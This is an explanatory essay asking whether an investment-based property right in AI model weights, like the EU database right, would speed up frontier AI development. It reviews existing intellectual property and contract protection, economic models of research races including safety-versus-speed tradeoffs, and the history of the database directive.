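# Would property rights in AI model weights speed up the race to build advanced AI?

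## What model weights are, how the law protects them now, and what a new right would add

Model weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what an AI model does. Those of a leading model cost a great deal to produce and almost nothing to copy. When this is true of books and inventions, intellectual property law usually gives the producer an exclusive right for a time, but many lawyers doubt that copyright or patents cover weights. One possible solution is an investment-based right, an exclusive right that a developer earns by spending money or effort, without having to show originality or invention. The European Union created such a right for databases in 1996. A similar right in weights would change how much frontier developers, the companies building models at or near the current highest level of ability, stand to gain by being first and lose by being copied. It could therefore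 affect the AI race, the competition in which developers or states have reason to hurry because they gain from being first.

### What training produces

A model's weights start as random numbers. During training, the model processes a large body of text or other data, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, describe the trained weights as arrays of numbers, often billions of them, which do nothing until a separate program (the inference software) runs the calculations they encode. Programmers can usually rewrite that software easily, so anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can run the model.

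*CloakLM* (2026), a technical paper on protecting weights while a model serves customers, explains why they are worth stealing. One compact file holds the results of months of engineering, curated data and millions of dollars of computing, and a competitor who obtains it can run or adapt the model at negligible marginal cost. "Negligible" is a bit strong, since running a large model takes expensive chips, but the competitor avoids the whole cost of development. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) also counts architectures, training recipes and alignment procedures among a developer's assets. Someone who has only the weights can use the current model but lacks the knowledge needed to build the next one.

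Others can benefit from a finished model in three ways. They can copy the file, or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data to change its behavior. They can also use distillation, which means training another model on its outputs to pass on some of its abilities. Distillation doesn't require access to the weights. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that the term traditionally meant training a small "student" model on the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigned to each possible output. It now also covers training on the teacher's written answers, or using the teacher to grade the student's work. People often combine these methods. Henderson and Lemley mention Alpaca, a small model that Stanford researchers made in 2023 by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on answers from an OpenAI system.

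Two imaginary cases illustrate what the law covers. Both involve a developer called Alder, which has spent heavily on a model that it offers only through a paid online service. In the first, an employee leaks the weights file onto the internet, and a rival called Birch downloads it and sells access to the same model. In the second, a rival called Cedar never sees the file, but opens accounts with Alder, collects millions of the model's answers and trains its own model on them.

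### Copyright

Copyright protects original expression, and US law requires a human author. A federal appeals court applied that rule against the inventor Stephen Thaler, who had named software as the author of a work (Penn Libraries), and the Supreme Court declined to take the case on 2 March 2026 (Garrett Ham's blog). Henderson and Lemley extend the reasoning from a model's outputs to its weights. Alder's staff choose the data and the training method, but the training process sets each number, and the staff have no more say over a particular weight than a client has over an artist's brushstrokes. US copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights look purely functional. Kluwer Copyright Blog (2024) reaches a similar result under EU law, on the grounds that a weight is a numerical value that nobody could express in any other way, and that expression dictated by technical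 function is not original.

The best counterargument is that weights resemble ordinary software. Copying a program's object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, infringes copyright even though hardly anyone can read it. The Intellectual Property Owners Association, an industry group, told the US patent office that AI tools should receive copyright on the same terms as other programs because people take part in making them. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas weights are not translated from any human text. That seems the better view, but courts have yet to test it. As of mid-2026, no US decision had squarely established copyright in weights, according to the US chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers. The guide's EU chapter calls copyright in weights doubtful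 and finds no ruling from the EU's highest court establishing it.

Alder therefore has at best an untested claim against Birch. It probably owns the copyright in its inference software, but Birch can use different software. An untested claim can still cause some trouble for the people it is made against. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta sent copyright takedown requests over unofficial copies of Llama in 2023, but gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the requests.

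Copyright gives Alder almost no protection against Cedar, because Cedar copies no code and Alder is not the author of its model's answers. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* likens distillation to the reverse engineering that US courts allowed in two disputes over games consoles, where the copier wanted a product's function rather than its expression. Even a successful copyright claim might not protect what makes a model valuable. Wolters Kluwer's *The Jungle Bird, El Diablo, and the Zombie*, a blog post on a legal study of machine learning models, concludes that protection would cover a model's particular arrangement but leave its functionality, the most valuable part, in the public domain.

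Developers also have a reason not to argue that their weights store protected expression, because songwriters who are suing them make the same argument. In November 2025 a Munich court held, in a case between the music rights society GEMA and OpenAI, that song lyrics memorised in a model's parameters were reproductions of those lyrics. Chambers notes that the decision binds no one outside Germany.

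### Patents

Patents reward inventions that are new and not obvious, regardless of what they cost to make. Model weights are numbers, and Chambers explains that bare numerical values fall outside the categories that US patent law recognises. The European Patent Office treats AI models as mathematical methods, which qualify only where they contribute to a technical solution to a technical problem. Alder can instead patent a specific improvement in how models learn or run. If it held a patent on a method that its model uses every time it answers a question, Birch would infringe that patent by running the leaked file. Cedar probably would not. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, a post from the legal blog IPKat, notes that infringement likely depends on the new model's internal design, so similar behaviour would not be enough.

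A patent application must also disclose the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to reproduce it. Developers therefore tend to patent selected improvements and keep their weights, data and know-how confidential.

### Trade secrets

Confidentiality is the main protection in practice. US federal law protects information that has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out, if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. EU law has similar conditions. Weights kept behind a paid service fit this description well, and Alder would have a good claim against the employee who leaked them, or against a rival that bought the file knowing where it came from. Its claim against Birch weakens as the file spreads, because public disclosure generally ends the secret. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, gives up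 this protection on release.

Trade-secret law is harder to use against Cedar. It forbids acquiring a secret by improper means, but National Law Review notes that US statutes have always made an exception for reverse engineering, the study of a publicly available product to work out how it was made. Independent development is lawful too. Sokhansanj adds that answers are hard to call secret when any account holder can get them.

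Alder's lawyers would probably reply that the scale of the extraction matters. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), as Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* recounts, the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. A federal appeals court allowed the trade-secret claim to proceed even though each quote was public. But those quotes came from the plaintiff's proprietary database, and the plaintiff also alleged that its code was copied. Cedar has taken neither a database nor code. It also remains unsettled whether distilling a model in breach of a service's terms counts as improper means. Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) presented one lawsuit as the coming test of that question. OpenEvidence, which runs a medical AI system, accused a Canadian rival in February 2025 of stealing trade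 secrets by extracting data from it. But OpenEvidence dropped its trade-secret and copyright claims, Steptoe reports, and kept only its claim for breach of contract, so the lawsuit did not test the question.

Allowing reverse engineering made more sense when it was hard. Mandel, Choksi and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do*, argue that because reverse engineering used to be slow and expensive, innovators had a head start over competitors even without a formal period of exclusivity, and that AI agents are now eliminating that head start for software. Distillation may be having a similar effect on models. The case for or against a new right depends largely on how much of a head start model developers still have without one.

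### Contract and terms of use

Contracts fill some of the gap. Henderson and Lemley collected the terms of the main providers in 2024 and found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbade customers to use their services to build competing models. If Alder's terms include the same ban, Cedar breaks its agreement as soon as it trains on the answers. But a contract binds only the parties to it. Birch never agreed to Alder's terms, and neither did a company that gathers Alder's answers from web pages where customers have posted them.

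US copyright law may also override such terms, since it displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Genius, a website whose users transcribe song lyrics, brought a contract claim against Google for displaying the transcriptions in search results. Genius did not own the lyrics and was trying to control their copying through its terms of service. A federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim in 2022. Henderson and Lemley consider distillation almost exactly the same scenario. Several other appeals courts follow a 1996 decision, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, under which copyright law hardly ever overrides an agreement between two parties, so the outcome may depend a good deal on where Alder sues.

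When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its terms. OpenEvidence has since done so, and its contract claim has survived a motion to dismiss, which is modest evidence that such claims can be viable. Computer-misuse law might also help Alder if Cedar used false identities to regain access after Alder had cut it off. Sokhansanj explains that an ordinary breach of terms is generally not enough for a claim under that law.

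Alder may also have rights in its training data, but they add little. US law has no database right, and it gives a collection of data only a thin copyright, if someone has selected or arranged the data creatively. Scraping everything available on the internet does not meet that test. The EU database right protects substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting data, Chambers notes, but not investment in creating it, so it may not cover data that a developer generates with its own models. Neither Birch nor Cedar has taken the dataset, and the French law firm Dreyfus points out that a trained model neither reproduces the original database nor, in general, lets anyone extract it.

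### What a new right would contain

Neither the United States nor the EU has a sui generis right in AI models, meaning a right created by its own statute for one kind of subject matter, outside copyright and patents. The law firm Marshall Gerstein lists a 2020 paper on the idea by a committee of the Intellectual Property Owners Association. Dreyfus says that some now advocate such a right, though no reform is planned.

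The effects of a new right would depend heavily on details that a legislature would have to settle. The right would cover the trained numbers but not code, architecture or training methods. A minimum investment of $100 million would limit it to a small group of companies, while a minimum of a few thousand dollars might give everyone who fine-tunes a model a right of their own on top of the original developer's. The term would not need to be long, because a frontier model can lose its lead within months and even three years might cover most of its commercial life. Exceptions could allow research, safety testing and work on compatibility. The holder would presumably be whoever paid for the training and bore the risk, so a developer and the cloud company that financed it could dispute who owns the right. Foreign developers might get no right at all. Kluwer Copyright Blog notes that the EU database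 right goes only to makers based in the EU, and a similar rule for weights would matter in a race between states.

The most important feature of a new right is which acts it forbids. A narrow right would forbid copying or redistributing the weights file itself. A broad right would also cover fine-tuned versions and models trained on the protected model's outputs. Both are property rights, enforceable against everyone, including people who never dealt with Alder. A misappropriation rule is weaker because Alder could use it only against a competitor, and would have to show that the competitor's taking was unfair.

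| Conduct | Narrow right | Broad right | Misappropriation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch sells access to the leaked model | Forbidden | Forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| A student downloads the leaked file to study it | Forbidden unless an exception applies | Forbidden unless an exception applies | Probably allowed |
| A company lawfully downloads an open-weight model and sells a fine-tuned version | Allowed, if the altered file counts as a new one | Forbidden without a licence | Depends on whether the taking is unfair |
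| Cedar trains on Alder's answers | Allowed | Forbidden | Depends on how Cedar got them |
| Another developer trains an equally good model independently | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The bottom row shows a difference from patents, which bind even those who make the same invention independently. But under a broad right, a developer could find it hard to prove that it worked independently. The web contains a lot of AI-written text, and a developer that scrapes it will unknowingly take in some of Alder's answers.

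The narrow right would add most where trade-secret protection ends, after a leak has become public or a developer has deliberately released its weights. The *Jungle Bird* post argues that no new right is justified, because developers already control access to their models in practice. Wolters Kluwer gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which customers could reach only through an online interface. That control keeps out copyists like Birch until the weights leak, but it does not stop Cedar, who uses the same interface as everyone else. Open-weight developers have given up that control.

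### Speed, concentration and secrecy

The effects of such a right on AI development fall under three measures, one of which is speed, the time between one frontier advance and the next. Catching up is different from speed. If Cedar uses distillation to get within a few months of Alder, the gap between them shrinks but the frontier does not move, although Alder may now feel pressure to advance it sooner.

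Concentration here means how few frontier developers there are and how much market power each has, such as the ability to charge high prices without losing customers. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models a market in which a smaller firm distils a larger firm's model, saves the cost of acquiring data and undercuts the larger firm on price. Users can benefit because the quality of the available models may rise. This result comes from a stylised economic model, not market data, but it shows a benefit that a broad right might take away. Sokhansanj goes further and argues that letting frontier labs learn from everyone else, while giving them broad rights to stop others learning from their models, would concentrate both capabilities and economic power.

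Secrecy concerns whether developers disclose their weights, architectures, data, training methods and test results. A new right could lead them to disclose more about some of these but not others. A narrow right might make Alder more willing to publish its weights, since it could still sue anyone who resold them. But Alder would have no new reason to publish its training recipe, which the right would not cover and which a rival could use to build the next model.

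## How an exclusive right could speed up or slow down a race

Economists have modelled research races since the late 1970s, mostly to understand patents. In these models, firms can spend more to finish sooner. An AI developer can probably do the same by hiring more researchers and renting more chips, and how much it spends depends on how much it gains by finishing first. An exclusive right in weights would increase that gain, so the simplest prediction is that it would speed up the race. But developers also learn from each other's models, and a right that stopped this learning would make research more expensive.

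### The standard model of a research race

Glenn Loury set out the standard model in 1979, and Lee and Wilde revised it in *Market Structure and Innovation* (1980). Several firms compete for a prize that goes to whichever succeeds first. Each picks a success rate, h, which is roughly its chance of succeeding in a given year. At a rate of 0.25, a firm working alone would wait four years on average. In Loury's model, firms pay for their research in advance. Lee and Wilde added a running cost, c(h), which stops when any firm succeeds.

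That change reverses one of Loury's main results. When more rivals enter, each firm invests less in Loury's model but more in Lee and Wilde's. Loury's firms invest less because their chance of winning falls while their costs stay the same. AI developers have both kinds of cost, because they order data centres years ahead but can rent chips or reassign staff at short notice.

Lee and Wilde's losers get nothing, which doesn't suit AI. A developer that comes second can still sell a model, and may be able to improve it by distilling the winner's. So let the winner receive V and each loser L, and let r be the discount rate, the yearly rate at which firms mark down future money. With n equal firms, each firm's best choice of h satisfies:

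c′(h)(r + nh) = rV + (n − 1)h(V − L) + c(h)

The term c′(h) is the cost of going slightly faster. It is multiplied by r + nh, the discount rate plus the combined success rate of all the firms, only to clear a fraction from the equation. The terms on the right-hand side are the reasons to hurry. A firm that waits another year for a prize worth V loses rV. Its rivals succeed at a combined rate of (n − 1)h, and if one does, the firm loses V − L, the difference between winning and losing. The firm also stops paying c(h) sooner if the race ends sooner.

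An exclusive right raises V because the winner sells its model without competition from copies, and it lowers L because the losers can no longer make those copies. Both changes push firms to go faster, and the effect compounds because when one firm speeds up, its rivals are more likely to lose and so speed up too.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and the amounts could be in billions of dollars. There are two firms, the discount rate is 0.1, and the running cost is c(h) = kh²/2, where k measures how expensive research is.

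| Case | k | V | L | Expected wait for the first success | Expected spending by both firms until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak protection | 100 | 60 | 40 | 2.1 years | 12 |
| Stronger right | 100 | 80 | 20 | 1.1 years | 23 |
| Stronger right that also blocks reuse | 200 | 80 | 20 | 2.1 years | 24 |

The stronger right nearly halves the wait by dividing the same total of 100 less equally between the winner and loser. In the bottom row, the right also stops developers from reusing each other's models, which doubles the cost of research. The wait is then about as long as under weak protection, but the industry spends twice as much. Each firm's expected profit falls from about 36 under weak protection to 35 with the stronger right, and to 31 when the right also blocks reuse.

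The wait also depends on how many firms are racing. If the stronger right drove one firm out, the survivor would take about 2.8 years even if it collected the whole 100. A third firm would shorten the wait in every case. Under weak protection, it would make the other two slow down slightly, because a losing firm gets 40, more than the 36 it expects from staying in the race. Under the stronger right, a loser gets only 20, so a third firm would make the other two speed up.

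The example probably exaggerates the effect of a right in weights, since a rival could still train an equally good model independently. L falls only for developers who would otherwise have copied or distilled the protected model. If V is 80 and L stays at 40, the wait is 1.4 years.

### The economic case for protecting models

The usual argument for intellectual property weighs incentives against access. *Market Design for AI* (2026), which deals with the content that models train on, describes the American version: exclusive rights preserve the incentive to create by stopping free riders, but they also make protected works more expensive and harder to use.

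*Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation* (Bessen and Maskin, 2009) starts from a formal version of the argument. Suppose a research project costs 20 and has an even chance of producing something worth 100. It is worth doing because its expected value is 50. But if imitators leave the inventor with only 30 percent of the value, the inventor expects 15 and won't start. A patent solves this problem. It also gives would-be imitators a reason to do their own research, which raises the chance that somebody succeeds. The same incentive can lead to too much research, because each firm ignores how its work lowers its rivals' chances of getting the patent. Bessen and Maskin find that patents are still better on average for a one-off invention, provided that very valuable inventions are common enough.

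Researchers who build technical defences against distillation make the same case for AI. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026), which describes one such defence, argues that blocking unauthorised distillation strengthens the incentive to invest in models and favours "genuine innovation rather than low-cost replication". It does not measure how much investment distillation deters. Writing about software, Mandel and colleagues argue more specifically that if anyone can copy a product almost instantly, quick and incremental work still pays, but competitors may take all the profit from anything that needs a large investment over a long time. Training a frontier model requires that kind of investment.

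In *Intellectual Property Justification for Artificial Intelligence*, Hilty, Hoffmann and Scheuerer (2020) argue that the state should create an exclusive right only where the market fails without one. They find no such failure for AI tools, because companies can already exclude competitors in practice. Outsiders can't easily see how a model works, the data and expertise stay inside the company, and customers often need continuing service that a copyist could not provide. They are also unpersuaded by the moral arguments for intellectual property, which rest on a person's labour, personality or contribution to society and so become weaker as people do less of the work. They are more open to protecting what AI systems produce, if producing it still takes real investment.

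They wrote in early 2020, years before distillation of commercial chatbots became contentious. Distillation weakens their argument because an outsider can now acquire some of a model's abilities without seeing inside it. It doesn't defeat the argument, because a developer could still recover its costs if distilled models arrive late enough or are poor enough. The economic case for a right therefore depends on how much revenue copying takes away.

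### When each model builds on earlier ones

Bessen and Maskin's main argument concerns industries in which each invention builds on the last and different firms try different approaches. Their example is spreadsheets, where Lotus 1-2-3 built on VisiCalc and Excel built on Lotus. An imitator in such an industry may later contribute something the original inventor would not have thought of. If an exclusive right stops it from imitating, that contribution may never come.

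Bessen and Maskin argue that licensing, which a defender of strong rights would propose, can fail even when a follower's idea is valuable and both sides would gain from a deal. The reason is that the owner doesn't know what the follower's research will cost. Suppose the cost is either high or close to zero. The owner can charge a large fee that only low-cost followers will pay, or a smaller one that high-cost followers will accept too. The smaller fee brings in less from low-cost followers, who would have paid the large one. If high-cost followers are rare, the owner therefore keeps the fee large and their research doesn't happen. Under that condition, and with the same assumption about valuable inventions as before, society is better off on average without patents. An inventor may also gain from being imitated, because it shares in the later progress.

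Bessen and Maskin cite evidence from oil fields and software. Owners of oil wells that share a reservoir could earn more by managing it jointly, but they have to agree about uncertain future profits, and in one case joint agreements fully covered only 12 of 3,000 oil fields. The software evidence is closer to AI. US courts greatly strengthened software patent protection in the 1980s and 1990s, and the firms that obtained most of the new patents then reduced their research spending relative to sales. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that stronger rights increase research, although much else was changing in the computer industry at the time.

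In Bessen and Maskin's model, patents are broad enough to block the next invention. A broad right in weights could also block later developers, except those who train independently. Bessen and Maskin also assume that imitators need time or specialised skills to enter the market, so the inventor keeps some revenue. They accept that some protection would be essential without such a delay, and a leaked weights file allows almost immediate copying.

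Bessen and Maskin advise limiting "knockoff" imitation while leaving room for developers who make something similar and add to it. That favours a narrow right, which would stop Birch from selling Alder's leaked model unchanged but leave Cedar free to train on Alder's answers. Cedar is harder to classify. If it combines those answers with its own methods and later finds improvements of its own, it is the kind of useful imitator they describe. If it only sells a cheaper and slightly worse version of Alder's model, it reduces Alder's profit and contributes little to the next model.

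Reuse makes research cheaper, so a right that prevents reuse raises k in the race formula. This effect may occur at a different time from the effect on V and L. In Bessen and Maskin's model, patents encourage too much research before anyone holds one and too little afterwards. A broad right could therefore speed up the first race after its introduction and slow later ones. Exclusive control over a set of human genes by the company Celera similarly reduced later research on them.

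### Leaders, followers and the size of the lead

The firms in the worked example have been equal so far, but in practice some developers are ahead. In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the monopolist loses the profit from its old product. A sole remaining firm in the example took 2.8 years to build the new model. If it already earned 4 a year from an older model that the new one would replace, it would take 3.8 years. A right that left one developer in control of the market could slow progress in this way.

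*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) surveys the later debate. In 1982, Gilbert and David Newbery showed that a monopolist may invest more in research than a newcomer when the newcomer could otherwise win the patent and break the monopoly. Jennifer Reinganum replied in 1983 that this result depends on the highest spender being sure to win. When research is uncertain and the new product makes the old one irrelevant, the monopolist again invests less. AI research is uncertain, and a new frontier model often makes its predecessor obsolete, so Reinganum's conditions seem to fit AI better. But the effect is probably small for now, because a developer with strong rivals will soon lose the profit from its old model whether or not it replaces the model itself.

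Research also accumulates, but the models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde assume that past work doesn't improve a firm's chance of succeeding today. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that no firm can pull ahead under that assumption, so all of them compete hard until one wins. If past work does help, a firm that has fallen behind may give up unless it has some way to jump ahead, and the leader can then reduce its effort. Distillation might let followers keep up, in which case banning it could reduce the pressure on the leader.

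A follower can also spend more than the leader in order to catch up. According to Gilbert, this sometimes happens in simulations by Doraszelski (2003), in which success depends on both current and past research, while the leader eases off and relies on what it has already learned.

Protection could also vary with the size of the lead. *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation* (Acemoglu and Akcigit, 2012) models an economy in which two firms compete in each industry and the leader may be one or more steps ahead. The law determines how soon the leader's protection ends, at which point the follower copies its technology and draws level. The best policy in the model gives stronger protection to leaders that are far ahead than to those slightly ahead, even though firms do less research when the gap is wide. Strong protection for a large lead gives every firm with a smaller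 lead a reason to extend it, and weak protection for small leads keeps the firms in many industries close together. This policy raises annual growth from 1.86 to 2.04 percent, with fewer people working in research. Weakening protection equally for everyone lowers growth.

These percentages describe a simulated economy and are not forecasts for AI. The reasoning still suggests that a right in weights could be limited to models well ahead of their competitors. Such a rule would be hard to apply, because a court would have to measure a lead that can disappear within months. It would also make a large lead more valuable, which is a drawback for anyone who thinks the race is already too fast.

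### What haste does to safety

In the models above, an earlier success is a benefit. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which hurrying can cause a disaster. Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

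If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the teams choose a safety level of s = μ/(en), where μ is the top of the range of possible capabilities, e is the level of enmity between teams, and n is the number of teams. If μ is larger than en, they choose complete safety. Safety falls when there are more teams or more enmity. It rises when capability varies more widely, because cutting corners then makes less difference to who wins.

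Enmity measures how much worse losing is than winning, so even a team that cares only about money and feels no hostility toward its rivals has an enmity of 1 − L/V. In the worked example, enmity is one third under weak protection, where V is 60 and L is 40, and three quarters with the stronger right. For two teams and an invented μ of 0.5, that increase raises the chance of disaster from 25 to 67 percent. If the right also reduced the number of teams from three to two, the chance would rise from 50 to 67 percent, so having fewer competitors would offset only part of the added danger. These percentages are not estimates of real danger, but in the model anything that widens the gap between winning and losing makes disaster more likely.

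*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into discounting, the hazard each developer imposes on everyone else, and the contest for the prize. An exclusive right would mainly affect the contest. With or without that right, a developer would bear only part of the harm from a disaster it caused.

Secrecy can make a race safer, but it can also make the race harder to slow down. Armstrong and colleagues find that the race they model is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts back on safety. If all the teams in the example knew each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster would be 52 percent under weak protection and 78 percent under the stronger right. But developers that want to slow down together have to know what the others are doing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the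 Speed of Frontier AI* cites 2026 work by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, who find that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that a developer's internal capabilities normally become visible only some time later, after deployment.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little experimental evidence. Its 341 participants played a race game in which unsafe development was faster and paid more but carried a private risk. They often chose unsafe development even when that risk could reach 90 percent, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. If companies behave similarly, a right that stopped followers from catching up by copying could lead them to take more risks. However, players in a game have far less to lose than a company does, and a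 company that fell far enough behind might leave the race.

### Two recent models of the AI market

Most of the models of research races predate modern AI. Two recent papers look more closely at how AI developers compete, but neither includes a race to build the next AI model.

*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, by Diptangshu Sen, Jibang Wu and Juba Ziani, models the larger firm as an incumbent with a fixed quality and price. The smaller competitor pays that price for the answers it trains on. More answers improve the competitor's model, with diminishing returns, but never make it as good as the original. In one illustration, the distilled model has half the quality of the original and a quarter of the price. If users' concern for quality is spread evenly, the distilled model's arrival cuts the incumbent's share of users from 40 to 10 percent and the share who buy nothing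 from 60 to 30 percent. Distillation therefore takes customers from the incumbent and brings in people who had found the original too expensive.

Sen, Wu and Ziani then add a regulator that sometimes catches the competitor, fines it and removes it from the market. They prove that a large enough fine always stops distillation completely if detection becomes more likely as the competitor distils more. Users can then be worse off, because the incumbent can charge monopoly prices. A broad right backed by large damages would work in much the same way. Where nobody can detect distillation reliably, the incumbent can instead release a smaller and cheaper version of its own model. This can push the competitor out of the market, and it is profitable if the extra revenue exceeds the cost of making and releasing the smaller model plus any sales the original loses to it. Developers therefore have some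 defence without a new right. The paper assumes that the quality of the incumbent's model is fixed, so it shows how copying moves profit between firms but not whether copying would lead the incumbent to improve its model sooner.

The other paper, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), examines how much a developer chooses to disclose, which bears on the hope that an exclusive right would reduce secrecy. In its analysis, a developer sets a licence fee and a level of openness, a second company adapts the developer's model for its own users, and a rival developer appears later. Openness makes the model easier to adapt, but published tools and configurations also make it easier for the second company to switch to the rival. That company learns from using the model, which gives it a reason to stay.

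The developer's best strategy depends on how strong this learning is. If it is weak, the developer is fully open, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave later. If it is stronger, the developer keeps the high fee but becomes less open to keep the customer. If it is stronger still, the developer lowers the fee and becomes somewhat more open, because the experience the customer gains will keep it from leaving. A right in weights might change little here, because the customer in the model doesn't copy any weights to switch. It switches because published tools help it adapt a rival's product.

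A legislature could instead require developers to disclose more in return for the right, as patent law does. But Xu and colleagues find that compulsory openness can backfire, because a developer that no longer expects to keep its customer may raise its fee so much that the customer does less with the model. This problem can disappear if customers can take their experience to another model.

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate a related economic model with data from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish AI models. They find that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so developers must be releasing models mainly for longer-term reasons. A right that brought in some extra licence revenue would affect only part of the decision to release a model openly.

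### What decides the direction

According to the race formula, a right speeds up the race if it raises rV + (n − 1)h(V − L), calculated at the firms' original success rate, by a larger factor than it raises the cost of research. If it raises the cost by the larger factor, the race slows down. In the worked example, the right raises V from 60 to 80 and lowers L from 40 to 20, which increases the quantity from 10.7 to 22.2. The right therefore speeds up the race unless it makes research at least 2.07 times as expensive.

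The less a right changes V and L, the smaller the increase in research costs needed to cancel out its effect. If weights seldom leak and distilled models take few customers, V might rise only from 60 to 62 and L fall only from 40 to 38. An 11 percent increase in research costs would be enough to slow the race. Whether the right speeds up or slows down the race therefore depends on how much copying now takes from the winner, compared with how much developers save by building on each other's models. The direction is harder to predict for a broad right because it could have large effects on both, whereas a narrow right would probably have small ones.

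The effect also depends on how many developers are near the frontier, because a right that removed the last serious competitor would slow the race even if it greatly increased the prize.

The effect also depends on whether developers can go faster. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that AI labs have reason to put every dollar they earn into the next training run, and cites an estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. If money or chips already limit what developers can do, a larger prize speeds them up only by attracting more investors or suppliers, while a loss of reuse slows them down directly. If neither firm in the worked example can spend more than the 2.8 a year it spends under weak protection, the stronger right leaves the wait at 2.1 years, and doubling the cost of research lengthens it to 3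 years.

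## The EU database right and its two official evaluations

The race formula does not establish how much more developers would invest if they had an exclusive right. The best evidence comes from the database right that the EU created in 1996. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, has evaluated it twice. The United States considered a similar right but never adopted it, so its large database industry provides a comparison. However, database makers were not racing each other as frontier AI developers are, so their experience is better evidence about investment, market power and disclosure than about speed.

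### Why the EU created the right

In the 1980s, European countries disagreed about whether copyright protected a plain collection of facts. The UK and Ireland protected such collections if compiling them had taken enough work, a standard called "sweat of the brow". France and most other continental countries required some intellectual creation, which a complete alphabetical directory lacks. Sganga (2023), in *Sui Generis Protection of Non-creative Databases*, reports that the UK had half of Europe's online database services in 1990. The European Commission took this as a sign that stronger protection had helped British producers, though they also benefited from publishing in English.

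When the European Commission proposed the Database Directive in 1992, it was thinking of databases sold on CD-ROM. Europe produced 15 percent of the commercial titles and the United States 56 percent, according to the Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018). The Commission hoped that a new right would close the gap by encouraging investment. It also wanted the same rules in every member state and a fair balance between database makers and users.

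The 1992 proposal was close to a misappropriation rule and milder than the property right that became law. It covered only electronic databases, forbade "unfair" extraction of their contents, and would have made some licences compulsory. The European Parliament changed "unfair" to "unauthorised". National governments then added paper databases and replaced the compulsory licences with a short list of exceptions.

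The Directive also raised the standard that databases must meet for copyright to the continental level. For British and Irish makers of plain compilations, the new right therefore replaced the copyright they lost, while most continental makers gained protection they had never had. This makes the right's effect harder to measure, because protection changed least in Britain, the country with the most databases.

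### What the right covers

The maker of a database earns the right by investing substantial money or effort in obtaining, verifying or presenting its contents. The right arises automatically, without registration. The maker can then stop others from extracting (copying) or re-utilising (making available to the public) all or a substantial part of those contents. Others may take smaller parts if they don't do so repeatedly and systematically, and rivals may gather the same information from the original sources.

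The Directive does not define "substantial", and some courts have required little investment. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted an investment of €4,000 as substantial. National courts have also disagreed about what share of a database counts as a substantial part, with answers ranging from 20 to 50 percent.

Protection lasts 15 years and starts again whenever the maker invests substantially in changing the contents. Makers who update a database continuously may therefore never lose protection. AI developers also update their models often, so the renewal rule for a property right in weights could matter more than the length of its term.

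Member states may allow three exceptions: copying a paper database for private purposes, extracting data for teaching or non-commercial research, and uses for public security or legal proceedings. The right's scope has shrunk since 1996. In 2004 the EU's highest court decided that spending on creating data, as opposed to collecting it, does not count toward qualifying for the right, and the Data Act of 2023 excluded data from connected devices.

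The Directive offered the right to database makers based outside the EU only if their own country introduced comparable protection, which put pressure on other governments to copy the European law. The Commission also proposed an international treaty on database protection in 1996. Sganga recounts that the US delegation responded with its own draft, but a diplomatic conference that December ran out of time to discuss the subject, and years of further talks produced no treaty.

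### Why the United States has no such right

American law had moved the other way in 1991, when the Supreme Court held unanimously in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* that a publisher could copy the white pages of a competitor's phone book, because copyright requires at least a little creativity. *Sui Generis Database Protection* (Cardinale, 2007) traces the later attempts to pass a law protecting databases. American producers told Congress that the Directive would leave their databases unprotected in Europe, and in 1996 a congressman introduced a bill that closely followed the European text but protected databases for 25 years. The House of Representatives passed a revised version twice in 1998, but the Senate never took it up.

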